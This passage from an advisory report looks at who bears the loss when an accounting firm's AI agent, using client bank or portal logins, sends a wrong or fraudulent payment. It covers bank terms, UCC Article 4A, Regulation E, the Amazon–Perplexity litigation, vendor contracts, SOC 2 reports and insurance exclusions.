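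Much of this applied before November to people a customer let into her account. Under the May version of its agreement, Wells Fargo treated everything a delegate did as authorised by the customer, including transactions she "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. If an agent had used Ruth's delegate login to make the same payment in June, the bakery would already have been in a weak position.

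Under Chase's new terms, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. The National Law Review gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, but More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, and Realtid both report that the agreement took effect on 27 October 2026. The dates might apply to different groups of customers, so Corran's clients should check the notice they received. According to More, the agreement also makes the bank's refusal of outside logins part of the contract.

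An older version of that contract, JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), dated March, makes the bank's records of a customer's instructions binding unless they contain an obvious error. The agreement also covers Chase's business banking site. The clause could matter in a dispute about what an agent sent. If the bank's records show a $9,000 instruction, the bakery would need strong evidence, such as the agent's own log, to argue that it sent $900.

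Corran may also owe the bank money directly. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, anyone who uses the bank's website to reach data on an account without being its owner or authorised user must cover the bank's resulting losses, including the cost of a data breach at that person's own firm. The clause applies whatever the firm has agreed with its client. It covers a bookkeeper who signs in with the baker's shared password, whether or not they use an agent. A court might not enforce a term that Corran accepted only by visiting a website, but Corran can avoid the question by having the client add Corran's staff as authorised users.

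### Why a business client usually bears the loss

Bank terms are subject to state law. Every US state has adopted Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs wire transfers and most other payments that a business instructs its bank to send. It does not cover debits that someone else pulls from the business's account.

A court would first ask whether the bakery authorised the $9,000 payment, either expressly or under the law of agency, which makes a person responsible for the acts of people she has allowed to act for her. The owner gave Corran the password, so the bank has a good argument that she authorised the payment. She could reply that she allowed Corran to download statements but not to make payments. The agreed security procedure would then usually decide the case.

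If the bank and the business agreed on a procedure, such as a password and a code, the bank can treat even an unauthorised payment as the customer's own when:

- the procedure was a commercially reasonable way of preventing unauthorised payments
- the bank followed it, along with any written restrictions the customer had given
- the bank acted in good faith.

The customer can still recover if she proves that the payment didn't originate with anyone she had entrusted with payments or the security procedure, or with anyone who got the means of access from a source she controlled. The bakery can't easily prove this, because its owner gave the password to Corran, which gave it to the agent.

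Courts have ruled both ways on whether a bank's security procedure was reasonable. In Patco v. People's United Bank (2012), thieves used a construction company's real credentials to send more than $500,000. The bank's software had flagged the payments as risky, but nobody acted. A federal appeals court held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. In Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth (2014), another appeals court sided with the bank over a $440,000 theft because the customer had declined a system that required two people for each payment.

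This makes two-person release more valuable. A client that refuses it is more likely to suffer a loss and has a weaker claim against the bank afterwards. If the bakery accepts it and tells the bank in writing to pay only payees on a saved list, the bank can't rely on the procedure for a payment to anyone else.

Article 4A generally doesn't let a bank and its customer change these rules by contract, so a clause that deems every agent's payment authorised shouldn't excuse a bank whose security procedure was unreasonable. This argument rests on the statute's text, and courts haven't yet settled how it applies to the new AI clauses. The clauses still help the bank on the earlier question of whether the owner gave the agent authority.

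A payment that the owner clearly authorised but that went to the wrong account is even harder to recover. If the agent enters the supplier's name with a stranger's account number, the receiving bank may generally rely on the number unless it knows that the name and number don't match.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It doesn't cover the bakery's account, even though the bakery has only one owner. A bank can't make consumers waive their rights under the act by contract. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) similarly notes that warnings from banks don't automatically override consumer law.

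Even a consumer may lose this protection by handing over her login. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers made by a "person" to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. It is unsettled whether software or its maker counts as a "person". Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026) says the liability question has no clean answer yet. It is an interview with the head of policy at a banking trade group, which has an interest in how regulators answer that question.

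If the bank refuses a refund, the bakery's owner will ask Corran to cover the loss. An accountant who causes a client loss by failing to take reasonable care is generally liable for it. Whether letting an agent use a shared bank password is careless depends on the facts, but Corran would struggle to defend it after the banks' public warnings. If the agent sends Ana's wages to someone else, the bakery still owes her the pay and can try to recover the loss from Corran on the same basis.

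### When the client agrees but the portal forbids agents

A client can let Corran act for her, but she doesn't own the bank's website or the supplier's portal. A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity centres on whether a user's consent is enough when the site's operator forbids agents.

Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring requests to stop. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without permission.

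On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. It reasoned that Comet acts on the user's direction, so the users were the ones who "accessed" Amazon's computers. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling concerned only the temporary ban. The lawsuit continues in the trial court, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

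The decision helps the makers of agents more than it helps accounting firms. If the person directing the agent accesses the site, then Corran's bookkeeper is accessing the client's portal, and she isn't the account holder. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), is less favourable to her. A company had collected data from Facebook accounts with their users' permission, and the court held that this permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company in writing to stop.

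A general clause in a portal's terms is a weaker basis for a computer-fraud claim than a letter addressed to Corran. A firm that received such a letter and kept its agent running because clients had agreed would be taking a serious legal risk. Courts outside the western states may decide both cases differently.

Under contract law, if the client's agreement with the portal forbids sharing her password, her consent doesn't cancel that agreement, and the operator can suspend the account. For each portal, Corran needs the client's written permission and terms that allow the kind of access it plans to use. If the terms forbid agents, a member of staff should do the work.

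### What contracts can shift

The engagement letter is Corran's best chance to settle responsibilities before anything goes wrong. It should state which systems the agent can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and which companies will receive the client's data. It can also assign tasks to the client, such as keeping the bank's security device and releasing payments herself.

Many letters also cap what the client can claim. Courts vary in how far they enforce these caps, and often refuse when the firm was grossly negligent. A cap doesn't bind people who didn't sign the letter, so it wouldn't limit a claim by the bakery's employees or a penalty under section 6713.

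The agreement with the agent's vendor usually favors the vendor. Software companies often limit their liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous year. If Corran pays $300 a month, the vendor might owe at most $3,600, while the overnight payroll error estimated earlier would cost $400,000 with a firm-wide login. Corran probably can't negotiate a large vendor's standard terms, but it can ask for a higher limit for data breaches and a duty to report them within a few days. It should also ask for notice before the vendor changes model providers, because the tax consents depend on which provider the vendor uses.

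Corran can ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls against the AICPA's criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A type 2 report is more useful because it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

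These categories apply to any kind of software, and a company may include only security. Auditors can add AI criteria from another framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI systems. A vendor could meet that standard and still sell an agent that lets the model choose the client.

Corran should therefore look for these details in the report:

- whether the system description includes the AI agent or only an older product
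- whether the auditor tested the separation between clients
- whether the report leaves out the company that runs the model, as auditors are allowed to do
- which controls the customer has to operate for the vendor's controls to work.

The last item can shift responsibility back to Corran. If the report assumes that customers restrict their own users' access, and Corran connected the practice login, the report gives Corran little assurance.

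### Whether insurance covers an agent

Corran's professional liability policy covers claims of careless work and is the most likely to pay if an agent miscodes a tax payment. A crime or cyber policy may cover stolen money or data. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, and seldom pays for a client's purely financial loss.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that can apply to professional liability and removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors. It isn't clear from this how many accounting firms have an exclusion in their policies, so Corran has to read the endorsements,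 which are the amendments attached to its own policy.

A policy without an AI exclusion can still leave gaps. Crime policies often treat a payment by someone the customer authorised differently from a theft by an intruder. An insurer could argue that the agent was an authorised user that made a mistake, while Corran would argue that whoever forged the invoice stole the money. Cover for payments made because of deception often has a much lower limit than the rest of the policy. Some policies also pay only if the firm confirmed new bank details by telephone, so a firm that doesn't call the flour supplier may have no cover for the loss.

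Insurers increasingly ask applicants about AI and about controls such as multi-factor authentication. If Corran answers that a person approves every change of bank details, but its agent can make one without approval, the insurer may try to cancel the policy or reject the claim. Before renewal, Corran should tell its broker in writing what access the agent has and ask which policy would pay for the $9,000 sent to the thief.
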